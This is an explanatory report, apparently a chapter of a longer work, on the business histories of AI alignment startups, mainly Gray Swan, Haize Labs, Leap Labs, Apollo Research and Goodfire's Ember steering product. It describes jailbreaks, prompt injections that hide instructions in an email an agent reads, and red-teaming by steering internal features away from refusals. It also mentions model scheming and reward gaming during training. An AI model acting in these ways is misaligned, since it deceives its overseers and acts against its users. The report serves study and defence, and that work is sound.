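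The comparison of numbers fits a startup that makes small technical improvements. It is less convincing for one that removes an obstacle to selling AI, because a single widely used product could affect demand across the industry. A reader of *AI Safety Needs Startups* thought AI's remaining faults were significantly slowing the race, and that laboratories would use each new alignment technique to justify racing harder. One of its authors replied that money and national security drove the race, and that developers did not need alignment research to justify it.

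### Does success help the mission?

BlueDot argues that success builds on itself. A growing company can attract engineers with shares and prestige, and its founders and early employees can later invest in other safety projects or fund them. Its products may also become part of systems that other businesses depend on. BlueDot cites Cloudflare as the company to emulate, which began by delivering web pages faster and now makes security decisions that affect much of the internet.

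Growth can also change who runs a company. *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, written by a founder, favours ambition but warns that a fast-growing company finds it harder to hire only people who share its mission and has to give votes to investors who put profit first. A commenter added that if most directions are harmful, people who pursue size above all will do harm in proportion to their success.

Anthropic is the most impressive example of a company's success producing money for good causes, and the one critics of safety companies cite most readily. Its founders' pledges are many times larger than all the grants alignment researchers have received. But Anthropic earned that wealth by building some of the most capable models in the world, work that many alignment researchers had hoped to slow down. Its success shows that a company founded by people worried about AI can become rich, but not that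 one can do so by selling alignment research.

A critic of BlueDot's essay said that safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their principles and almost always made things worse. A co-author replied that there were too few examples to establish a pattern. He accepted that Anthropic was speeding up AI development, but credited it with arguing for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the 2025 discussion of which startups help safety, another critic first claimed that every company founded by safety-minded people had done more harm than good, then limited the claim to companies building general frontier models. The broad charge against alignment companies therefore lacks evidence, but with so few examples, nobody can yet point to several that grew large and kept their purpose.

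A company's history can show whether it found paying customers, where its money and staff came from, whether its paid work resembled the research it was founded to do, and what it did with any success. Conjecture's difficulty in finding customers and Elicit's turn towards general research already count against the more hopeful versions of the argument. No company's history can show how much its tools reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, or whether AI would have advanced more slowly without those tools.

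## Smaller alignment startups and their search for customers

Six alignment startups that opened after 2022 went looking for customers. Gray Swan and Haize Labs attacked language models to find their weaknesses. Leap Labs and Guide Labs wanted to make models easier to understand, Apollo Research tested them for deception, and Softmax studied how AI systems learn to cooperate. None has published its revenue, so the evidence of how they fared comes from the customers they name, the money they raise and changes in what they offer.

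### Selling attacks to AI developers

Gray Swan began with research that AI developers already wanted. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it with Andy Zou in 2024, according to the directory entry *Gray Swan AI*. Kolter and Fredrikson had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. Such attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make it leak data or do something else its user didn't ask for.

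Gray Swan has three connected products. Arena is a standing competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. Shade automatically attacks a customer's system before release, and Cygnal monitors the system in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. Gray Swan trains Shade and Cygnal on the more than one million attacks it has collected through Arena, so an attack that one contestant discovers can help test and protect every customer's system.

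In May 2026 Gray Swan raised a $40 million Series A led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. The round was nearly three times the current median. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, counts more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and 11 recent system cards that cite Gray Swan. System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Because the developers publish the cards themselves, these citations are better evidence than most startups can offer.

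Gray Swan probably can't grow large enough for its investors by selling only to frontier developers, because there are only a few of them. The company gave no valuation, but if the investors bought the median stake of 18%, it was worth about $220 million. A tenfold return would then require a value of $2.2 billion, even before dilution, and much of that growth would have to come from ordinary businesses. Gray Swan plans to spend part of the new money on sales. Snowflake, a data company whose investment arm joined the round, has already built Gray Swan's protection into its own platform.

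Madrona's reasons for investing in Gray Swan also concern business customers. In *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, Madrona argues that companies will mostly confine AI agents to small projects until they can secure the agents. If so, Gray Swan's success would speed up the use of AI, the same side effect that a reader had raised with Hobbhahn about his monitoring software.

Gray Swan's work is only partly alignment research. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction is doing what its user intends, but the threat comes from a human attacker. A model that pursued a harmful aim of its own would need different tests, although a monitor that blocks dangerous actions might stop some of that model's actions too.

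### How Haize Labs moved from testing models to building agents

Haize Labs started in the same market and left it within three years. Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded the company around the start of 2024, and the founding team turned down places on Stanford doctoral programmes for it. Haize Labs' job advertisement *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs* describes their early plan to build basic safety tools for language models. The first users were the companies that made the models, and six months after the founding these included Anthropic, AI21 and Scale AI.

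The first backers were mostly people from the industry, including founders of Hugging Face, Replit and Okta. The venture firm General Catalyst invested later. A company description that PamPam reposted puts the funding at $13 million, about three times the current median for a seed round.

Haize adapted fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program sends a system many unusual inputs until something goes wrong. A frontier developer can use such tests to learn whether any of its millions of users could get a model to do harm.

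Large businesses then became customers too. Haize named Air Canada, Epic Games, banks and insurers. An airline has less reason than the earlier customers to worry about what strangers might do with a general model, and more reason to worry about whether its own agent answers passengers' refund questions correctly. A test can show that the agent is unreliable, but someone still has to fix it, so the company that found the faults can offer to repair the agent or build a better one.

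Haize Labs first sold businesses a platform for testing and monitoring AI. By April 2026, according to Jobera's *Haizelabs*, it was advertising jobs at an "agent foundry" that would bring superintelligence to specialist fields. On an undated recruitment page, it described its goal as "the AI that builds the AI". By August, according to AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, it was building agents for businesses, with adversarial testing as one component of the package. Its staff examined a customer's data, built an agent, compared it with human experts on new cases and taught the customer how to run it.

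Haize's research also shifted, to how to train and evaluate a model when nobody can directly check whether its answer is correct, the problem Ought had started with. One result was Verdict, a framework that uses several language models as judges. One judge might assess an answer, a second check that assessment, and others debate it before the system combines their judgments.

Another was a training method called TournO. Suppose a model writes four replies to a complaint. Scoring each reply separately gives the model a training signal, but the model can learn to get high scores without writing better replies. TournO also compares the replies in a small tournament, so the model learns which ones beat the others, and it adjusts the weight of the two signals during training. Methods like this could help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Haize was using its research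 to make agents better at paid work, which also makes AI more capable.

On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that buys specialised software firms and adds AI to their products, announced that it had bought Haize. Beacon owned 45 such firms, whose customers ranged from campgrounds to construction companies. According to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026), Haize's team became Beacon's applied AI research group under Tang, and Li moved with him.

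Tang explained the sale by saying that the largest companies would have plenty of AI anyway, and that it was harder to make AI useful to the rest of the economy. Haize had already been helping small businesses for free. This work for clients such as family restaurants and immigration law firms helped attract Beacon, according to *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026).

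The founders moved from giving AI developers safety tools to making business software more reliable. They kept their methods for testing and judging AI, but they seem to have given up independent testing of frontier models, since the team's announced job is to serve Beacon's own companies. It is unclear who, if anyone, has taken over the team's work for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The reasons are harder to establish. Frontier developers may have bought less than Haize hoped or done more testing themselves, or the founders may have seen a larger market elsewhere. Neither side disclosed the price, which would have helped show whether the sale was a success or a rescue. General Catalyst had invested in both companies and had led Beacon's $225 million round three months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). A shared investor can make a good deal easier to arrange,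 but can also find a buyer for a company with few other options. Haize does not seem to have been collapsing, because its staff had grown by 20% in a year, according to Simplify's *Haize Labs*.

### Interpretability finds a use in science

Leap Labs changed direction more sharply. Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded it in 2023, soon after Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins attracted attention by finding "glitch tokens", pieces of text that made OpenAI's models behave strangely. Rumbelow first sought philanthropic money. According to ARM Fund's grant record, *Jessica Rumbelow*, the new organisation planned to automate interpretability for many kinds of model and fund its long-term research through commercial uses.

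In its launch announcement, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a trained model, ideally with its training data, and explain what the model had learned. The founders wanted to slow down powerful general systems by publicly demonstrating their failures, and eventually to put a safety tool into the development process of every leading AI laboratory. They also hoped to speed up narrow systems that could help scientists, an aim they called an important "side quest".

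By 2025 the side quest had become the business. Leap's product, the Discovery Engine, works in roughly three steps:

1. It trains neural networks on a scientist's data, for example to predict how a plant's roots will grow from its genes and the soil.
2. It uses interpretability methods to find the patterns on which those predictions depend.
3. It compares the patterns with published research, so that the scientist can see which may be new.

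Leap's paper, *The Discovery Engine*, claims that the engine needs hundreds of samples instead of hundreds of thousands, and that it is hundreds of times faster than analysis by hand. Leap's collaborators at IPSiM, a French plant science institute, said they would typically have spent months scrolling through spreadsheets to make sense of their data. The engine found the relationships in the data in less than an hour.

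Outsiders could see this need and might pay to meet it, whereas frontier developers had interpretability teams of their own. Leap Laboratories chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Its profile on the AI Conference website presents agriculture as a way into the larger but more difficult market for medicines, since the data are similar and companies such as Bayer work in both. It is unclear how many companies have paid for the engine. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, an entry in a company database, puts Leap's total funding at $3 million, but Leap has not confirmed that.

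Rumbelow described the new approach in *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). A pattern counts as a discovery only if the interpretation correctly describes what the model learned and what the model learned is true of the world. One reader thought both conditions usually fail. For example, if laboratory staff planted one variety a week before the others, a model might predict longer roots for that variety, and even an accurate interpretation of the model would mislead a plant breeder.

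The reader suggested that Leap run the engine on artificial data with known causes, or add a meaningless variable that happens to match the result and see whether the engine reports it as important. Sharkey and colleagues had used artificial data in the same way to test sparse autoencoders. The spreadsheets surprised another reader, because ecologists had been using statistical software and machine learning for a decade. Leap may have been selling to laboratories without an analyst.

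The two tests also show how much interpretability for scientific customers differs from interpretability for alignment. An alignment researcher needs the first, an accurate account of the model, but may have no use for the second. A scientist cares about the model only as a way to learn about plants or metals. Leap usually trains a new model on each dataset so that its findings don't include patterns learned from other data. A method that works on these models may not work on a large language model trained on much of the internet.

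Rumbelow's 2025 account of the company does not mention public demonstrations of dangerous failures or safety tools for AI laboratories. Investors were not necessarily the reason. According to Leap Labs, she became interested in the subject in 2019 while building AI systems for pathology, when a model seemed to have learned things that she did not know. If this history is accurate, science was her earlier interest. She also still writes about language models. Her newest LessWrong post, under the name jessica mary, examines how sparse autoencoders find features.

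Reticular, founded by two former MIT roommates, also turned to biology. It offers drug companies a way to steer AI models of proteins by finding interpretable features inside them. According to a company description at StartupOG, its founders reported the first such features a week after the switch and were running trials with biotechnology startups.

### Models that are readable from the start

Guide Labs stayed with language models but rejected the usual way of interpreting them. Most interpretability researchers take a finished model and try to work out what it learned. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* argues that this has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. For example, the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. Guide Labs instead trains models that have human-understandable concepts built in.

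Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in seed money, more than twice the current median. Initialized Capital led the round, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator also invested, according to the company. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. A user can trace any word or part of a word the model writes to the parts of the prompt, the concepts and the training data that contributed to it. If the model gave bad medical advice, a developer could check whether the error came from a misinterpreted question or a bad source in the training data.

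Users can also turn a concept up or down while the model is running, without retraining it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) suggests that this could replace thousands of safety training examples. If it worked on much larger models, it would be a significant advance for alignment, because developers could change a model's behaviour directly and see what they had changed.

Guide Labs reports that its small model, Steerling-8B, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, which suggests that readability need not reduce performance much at that size. The results so far do not establish that a frontier model built this way would perform as well as its rivals. Customers also have to adopt a new model to get the full benefit, whereas they can use a tool for existing models with the one they have. Conjecture had faced a similar objection to cognitive emulation.

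In June 2026 Guide Labs introduced Clarity, which its *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* describes as a way to see which part of a prompt is responsible for an output. This is less ambitious than tracing an answer back to its training data, but a business can understand and try it quickly. Guide Labs has stayed close to its founding idea, though it is still unknown whether businesses will pay for it.

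### Companies that put research first

Softmax has so far avoided seeking customers. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, started it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. a16z's *Emmett Shear on building AI that actually cares beyond control and steering* summarises Shear's view that trying to control AI is a fatal mistake. He wants systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests. The company calls this "organic alignment" and expects that agents able to stay aligned with one another will also stay aligned with people.

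Softmax studies this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents act in the same simulated world and each changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers can look for the conditions in which the agents learn to help one another. Shear thinks others confuse the question of whether a system can align with others with the question of whether it does. An obvious weakness of the approach is that agents that cooperate well with each other in a simulation might not show humans the same care.

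In June 2025 Softmax had no near-term business model. Shear compared it to pharmaceutical research, in which discovery comes first, according to TBPN's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025). But Softmax would be selling a theory of cooperation rather than a drug it could patent, and the most likely buyers are the frontier developers whose approach Shear rejects.

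The company was still pursuing the same research in November 2026, and Softmax's *Who we are* listed more than 20 people. Goldstein had left daily work but remained on the board, alongside the founder of Lionheart Ventures. It is unclear how much Softmax has raised. Its investors have evidently accepted a long wait, which shows that equity can pay for speculative alignment research for at least a year or two, though a founder without Shear's record might not get the same terms.

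Donors supported Apollo Research for more than two years before it entered the market. It studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. When it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, the new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Fifty Years led Apollo's seed round, as it had led Elicit's.

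Apollo Research set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring and controlling coding agents. It planned to sell first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents and later to adapt the tools for a wider market. By choosing problems that it expects to recur in more capable systems, Apollo hopes to avoid the drift that Hobbhahn had warned about. Apollo can keep to this choice most easily while its customers are few and technically expert. As the market widens, more customers will want the everyday reliability that Haize's customers wanted.

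After nine months, Apollo's publications showed little sign of drift. In May it was hiring for scheming research and monitoring. In September Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. That month Apollo also argued that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's own employees, because testing only the finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in training. Donors still pay for part of this research, so Apollo's record does not yet show what equity alone would support.

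### Who buys a testing company?

A frontier developer can also buy a company instead of its services. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI "coworkers". Promptfoo was a security company and had never presented itself as an alignment laboratory, but it sold the same kind of tests as Gray Swan and Haize.

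Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test their applications. They soon found that worries about security and other risky behaviour were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies, so they focused on addressing those worries. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that, by the time of the sale to OpenAI, 130,000 developers a month were using the software, as were teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies. The company had 23 employees.

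Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million, and its last round, in July 2025, reportedly valued it at $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Investors in that round would have needed OpenAI to pay about $860 million for a tenfold return. OpenAI did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell how well those investors did.

The purchase shows that frontier developers will buy testing technology, which gives investors in similar companies some hope of an exit. It is much weaker evidence that they would buy an alignment laboratory for its research, because OpenAI bought widely used software that made its own product easier to sell to businesses. Anaconda, which makes tools for programmers, had a similar purpose when it bought the security startup Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance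 Platform*, 2026).

Such sales can also reduce independent scrutiny. Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the main software free and open and to keep supporting other developers' models, but a business that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns. The loss of independence would be more serious if a developer bought a company that tested the developer's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

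### Where the customers led

Companies that tested AI systems for misuse found named customers fastest. Their tests produced results quickly, and frontier developers, banks and airlines all had a reason to want them. But there were few frontier developers, so Gray Swan and Haize looked to ordinary businesses for growth, and Apollo plans to do the same. Conjecture had also turned to business customers once it needed revenue. These customers mostly want agents that make fewer mistakes and protection from attackers. Meeting those needs can help with alignment but does not require solving its hardest problems.

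Interpretability was harder to sell for its original purpose. Leap and Reticular found uses for it in science, and both turned to models very different from the ones that worry alignment researchers. Guide Labs kept working on language models but had not yet shown that its approach could compete at the frontier. The research furthest from any product continued at Softmax, whose investors were willing to wait, and at Apollo, where donors shared the cost.

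These patterns come from companies that left a public record. Startups announce funding rounds and acquisitions, but one that runs out of money may just stop updating its website. Since most startups don't get from a seed round to a Series A within two years, some alignment companies have probably closed unnoticed. Their absence makes finding customers look easier than it was. Some founders may also have failed because they refused to change direction. If so, the surviving companies make alignment founders seem more willing to abandon their original research than they generally are.

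## Goodfire's first products and customers, 2024–2025

Eric Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath in San Francisco in June 2024, six months after publishing his list of possible alignment businesses. They registered it as a public benefit corporation and planned to sell tools that let developers examine the inner workings of AI models and correct problems they found.

Ho and Balsam had already built a company together, the recruiting firm RippleMatch. Ho led it to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and Balsam, its first engineer, ran its main platform and machine learning teams. According to Mehta's profile *Goodfire* (2025), published by the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, Balsam added AI to RippleMatch's products and found the models hard to work with because nobody could see how they reached their answers. He suggested to Ho that a startup might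 be a good place to do AI research.

McGrath brought the scientific experience, having helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. He left Google in March 2024, wanting to found a company that would make interpretability useful. He met Ho and Balsam after writing a document that set out many beliefs they also held.

### Two funding rounds in eight months

In August 2024 Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital also invested (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Menlo invested through its Anthology Fund, which it leads jointly with Anthropic, so Goodfire had a link to a frontier developer from its first round.

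Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. Lightspeed, Work-Bench and South Park Commons invested again, and Anthropic, B Capital and Wing invested for the first time, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) says that Anthropic had never before invested directly in another company and that it considered interpretability one of the best ways to make models understandable. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner responsible for the investment, joined Goodfire's board.

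Neither Goodfire nor Menlo announced a valuation. The round was about three and a half times the current median Series A. Goodfire had released its main product only four months earlier, so the investors were probably investing in the researchers and their prospects more than in existing sales.

### How Ember worked

Goodfire released a free trial version of its software in September 2024 and the full product, Ember, that December. Customers used Ember through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. It ran two of Meta's openly available language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Goodfire described how the trial version worked, and Ember followed the same basic steps:

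1. Run the model on some text and record the activity in one of its middle layers.
2. Pass that activity through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites it as a short list of active features. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on chatbot conversations, because features learned from ordinary web pages were less useful for controlling a chatbot.
3. Label the features. Goodfire collected texts that activated a feature weakly or strongly and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what they had in common. To check a label, it gave a language model the label and four texts, only one of which activated the feature, and asked which one it was.
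4. Choose a feature to change. A customer could search the labels or see which features had contributed most to a particular word in the model's answer.
5. Raise or lower the feature, convert the edited list back into activity, and let the model's remaining layers finish the answer.

The fifth step has to allow for the autoencoder's mistakes, since it never rebuilds the activity perfectly. If x is the real activity, c the list of feature strengths and D the table of feature directions, then

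x = Dc + e

where e is everything the autoencoder missed. Goodfire replaced c with the edited list but left e alone. If a customer raised a single feature by an amount δ, the new activity was therefore

x′ = x + δd

where d is that feature's direction. This is called feature steering, and it amounts to pushing the model's activity a chosen distance in a chosen direction.

Ho made the case for steering to customers in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024. Developers usually control a model by writing instructions in its prompt or by training it further. Ho argued that instructions soon stop helping and often break something else, while further training is slow and can teach the model things nobody intended. A feature can instead be adjusted like a slider. A company with ten kinds of customer could use one prompt and adjust conciseness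 and technical detail for each, instead of maintaining ten prompts. Ho acknowledged that steering could not give a model new knowledge.

Ember also included Auto Steer, which chose features for customers. A customer typed a short description, such as "be more humorous". Auto Steer generated examples with and without that behaviour, looked for features that distinguished them, and set the strength of each feature.

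### Making Llama talk like a pirate

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire gives an example of steering with a single feature. It asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for pirate speech. At each strength, Claude scored the answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

| Strength of the feature | What the model wrote |
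|---|---|
| 0.4 | An ordinary answer with a few touches of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | The style changed completely |
| 0.6 | Most facts were correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts were wrong, with quantities shrunk to an everyday scale and given in units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim was wrong |

Claude still gave the last answer a high score, because Goodfire had not asked it to check the facts. A customer who relied on a similar automatic test could have released a model whose answers sounded right but were false.

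Goodfire did not know how steering had damaged the model's knowledge. A large steering change may produce activity unlike any that occurred in training, so that later layers no longer process it properly. Black and colleagues had seen something similar at Conjecture, when they scaled up an image classifier's activity and it misclassified a cougar as a cheetah.

Goodfire had reported other problems with the trial version. Some features changed the model's behaviour reliably, while others that looked much the same did almost nothing. The researchers suspected that the model spread some features over several layers, so changing one layer left most of the feature untouched. Suppressing a behaviour was harder than encouraging it, because the autoencoder often found several near-copies of a feature and the customer might have to turn them all down. Some of the most influential features were active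 on punctuation marks, and Claude tended to label them as being about punctuation when they stored information about the surrounding text.

### Comparing steering with a written instruction

Other researchers later tested whether steering worked better than just telling the model what to do. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with a written instruction on 171 exam questions from 57 subjects. They tried 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, formal or misleading, on both sizes of Llama. A language model scored each answer out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and, separately, for how coherent it was.

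| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no attempt to change behaviour | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, written instruction | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, no attempt to change behaviour | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, written instruction | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

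Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than the instruction did, but made their answers less coherent and less accurate. The damage varied greatly by behaviour. When Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational and accessible", it answered only 25% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Steering it to be concise lowered its score by only a few points.

Sprejer and colleagues concluded that a written instruction gave the best overall balance. This is open to some doubt, because on average the instruction barely changed the larger model's behaviour, which may be partly why it preserved accuracy. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they changed behaviour by the same amount, then measure how much each reduced accuracy.

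Other experiments also favoured instructions or found steering unreliable. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a refined method of steering Llama 3.1 8B that improved on earlier results but still worked less well than a simple instruction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main steering results on a Llama model. They reproduced the basic effect, but it depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they had trouble telling similar features apart. They judged the method too unreliable for uses where safety depends on it.

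These results undermine Ho's argument that steering would succeed where instructions failed. He had also claimed that steering was precise, writing in the same 2024 post that users could increase the number of balloons in a generated picture by 20%, which he said prompting alone could not do. In April 2025 Goodfire still advertised Ember as a way to "precisely shape" a model's behaviour. But Ho conceded that month that such intervention "remains crude and at a high level and not precise", according to Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*.

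Steering looks more promising when it is used only occasionally. Goodfire built a version of Llama that turned up its refusal feature when it detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks, and reported that this made the model much harder to attack without reducing its performance. Ordinary conversations would mostly go unsteered and so avoid the losses that Sprejer and colleagues measured. Their tests did not cover this use of steering, which was the part of Ember closest to alignment.

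### Rakuten pays to read a model

Goodfire's best-documented commercial project was for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and did not involve steering. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before the messages went any further. The method had to be cheap enough to run on every message and work in both English and Japanese. To protect privacy, Goodfire could train the system only on invented messages.

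Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the design, in which Llama 3.1 8B reads each message alongside the main model. A sparse autoencoder turns Llama's activity into features, and a small classifier called a probe uses them to identify personal information in the message.

The team compared probes that used autoencoder features with probes that used Llama's raw activity. It trained both kinds on invented messages, but the autoencoder probes worked much better on real messages from Rakuten. The best probe scored 96% on a measure that combines the share of items it found with the share of its findings that were correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the personal information. Larger models that did about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

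The team had also trained a much smaller language model directly for the task, and it found as many items exactly as the probe did and more of them at least in part. Goodfire's researchers told readers that in some situations they shouldn't use a probe. They argued that once a company is already reading a model's activity, it can add more probes for almost nothing, whereas a specially trained model needs further training for each new task. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, an account for prospective customers, advertised "best-in-class recall" and did not mention the smaller model.

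Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes, and Goodfire knew of no earlier business that had used autoencoders to guard a language model. Rakuten almost certainly paid for the work, since Goodfire presents Rakuten as a customer and Ember as the service it provided, but neither company disclosed a price.

Alignment researchers who want to detect deception face a technical problem much like Goodfire's in filtering phone numbers, though the filtering is not itself alignment research. They also have few real examples and must often train on invented ones. The Rakuten result surprised Goodfire because earlier studies, including one on detecting strategic deception, had found that autoencoder features usually did no better than raw activity and worked less well on unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggested several explanations for the result, including the Japanese text and its unusually small autoencoder,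 so it may not carry over to deception.

### Partners in science and medicine

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, gave Goodfire a very different kind of model to study, called Evo 2. It was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life and predicts how a DNA sequence continues. Its output is strings of genetic letters, which people can't read the way they read a language model's answers, so it is hard to tell from them what Evo 2 has learned.

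Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers and compared the resulting features with parts of the genome that biologists had already identified. Some features marked boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes. Others marked sites where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off, or DNA that viruses had left in bacteria. Most of the features matched the known elements well, according to Mehta. Evo 2's training data did not label these elements, so the match is good evidence that the autoencoder found something real.

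In Goodfire's Series A announcement, Patrick Hsu, one of Arc's founders, credited the company's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts", but the announcement did not identify any. Goodfire's work with Arc appears to have been a research collaboration, with no disclosed fee, that also gave Goodfire valuable publicity while it was raising money.

In July 2025, Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI, which uses AI and automated laboratories to develop new materials. Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* describes a plan to build models that propose materials with a desired property. Goodfire would examine what the models had learned about physics and chemistry. The announcement gave no results, and the only public information about the partnership is promotional. Radical AI had recently raised $55 million and could have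 paid for the work, but the announcement gave no financial terms.

In September 2025 Goodfire announced a similar project with the Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit hospital group, to look inside genomic models for signs of disease still unknown to doctors. Mayo disclosed that it had a financial interest in the technology and might receive revenue from it. This makes the project more commercial than an ordinary academic collaboration, although neither side said who was paying whom.

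Goodfire's early users also included the alignment organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Haize used the software to look for jailbreaks by manipulating a model's internal features. Testers normally have to guess which prompts might make a model misbehave, but with access to its features they can push it towards harmful answers or away from refusals and see where its defences are weak. In November 2024 more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon, where some tried to detect attacks or remove dangerous knowledge from a model. These users did more than Rakuten to advance Goodfire's stated mission, but probably brought in little money.

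### What the research was for

Goodfire's autoencoders for Llama served both alignment research and its product, Ember, which could not run without them. In January 2025, Goodfire made them available for any researcher to download (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

Goodfire's work on R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also helped both outside researchers and Goodfire's own efforts to attract investors. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reported features for behaviours such as backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Few independent researchers could afford to run a model that large, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Two days after publication, Menlo cited the work in announcing the Series A and called Goodfire the only laboratory able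 to interpret R1.

*Paint with Ember*, released in May 2025, was mainly a product demonstration. Users painted a concept, such as a galloping horse, onto the squares of a 16-by-16 grid where they wanted it to appear, and an image model then drew the picture. The tool showed that steering could work on images, but it had little to do with alignment. The Evo 2 research mostly served biology, although it also tested whether interpretability methods can recover facts that people can verify.

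Four other publications from the summer of 2025 had a clearer connection to alignment than to anything Goodfire was selling:

- a study that repeated an existing method for tracing a model's computation, using a simple mechanism that researchers already understood
- a review of research on such computations
- a method for discovering rare unwanted behaviours by amplifying the difference between models
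- a new way of dividing a network's parameters into understandable parts.

All four appeared in the months after the Series A, so raising more money did not stop Goodfire from publishing research without an obvious buyer in that period. But a list of publications doesn't show how the staff divided their time, and teams working for customers may have done much more work than they published.

### Lee Sharkey's path from Conjecture

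By April 2025 Goodfire's team included Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic. It also included Lee Sharkey, whose work at Conjecture had helped make Ember possible.

After leaving Conjecture, Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research and became its chief strategy officer, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. At Apollo he turned to a problem that sparse autoencoders leave open. They describe the activity passing through a network, but not the parameters that process it, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed when the model is in use.

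Sharkey's answer was parameter decomposition, which splits those numbers into components. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) discusses its three requirements with him. The components must add up to the original parameters, so that the explanation is faithful to the network. The network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Ideally, a model that translates French and does arithmetic would have separate components for the two skills, and researchers could remove the arithmetic components without affecting its French.

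Apollo published the first version of the method in January 2025. Sharkey then moved to Goodfire, which released a more scalable version in June as *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. His team was still developing the idea in May 2026, when it published results on language models. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents the method as a response to the limitations of sparse autoencoders. Goodfire was thus paying Sharkey to improve on sparse autoencoders, the technique behind its own product.

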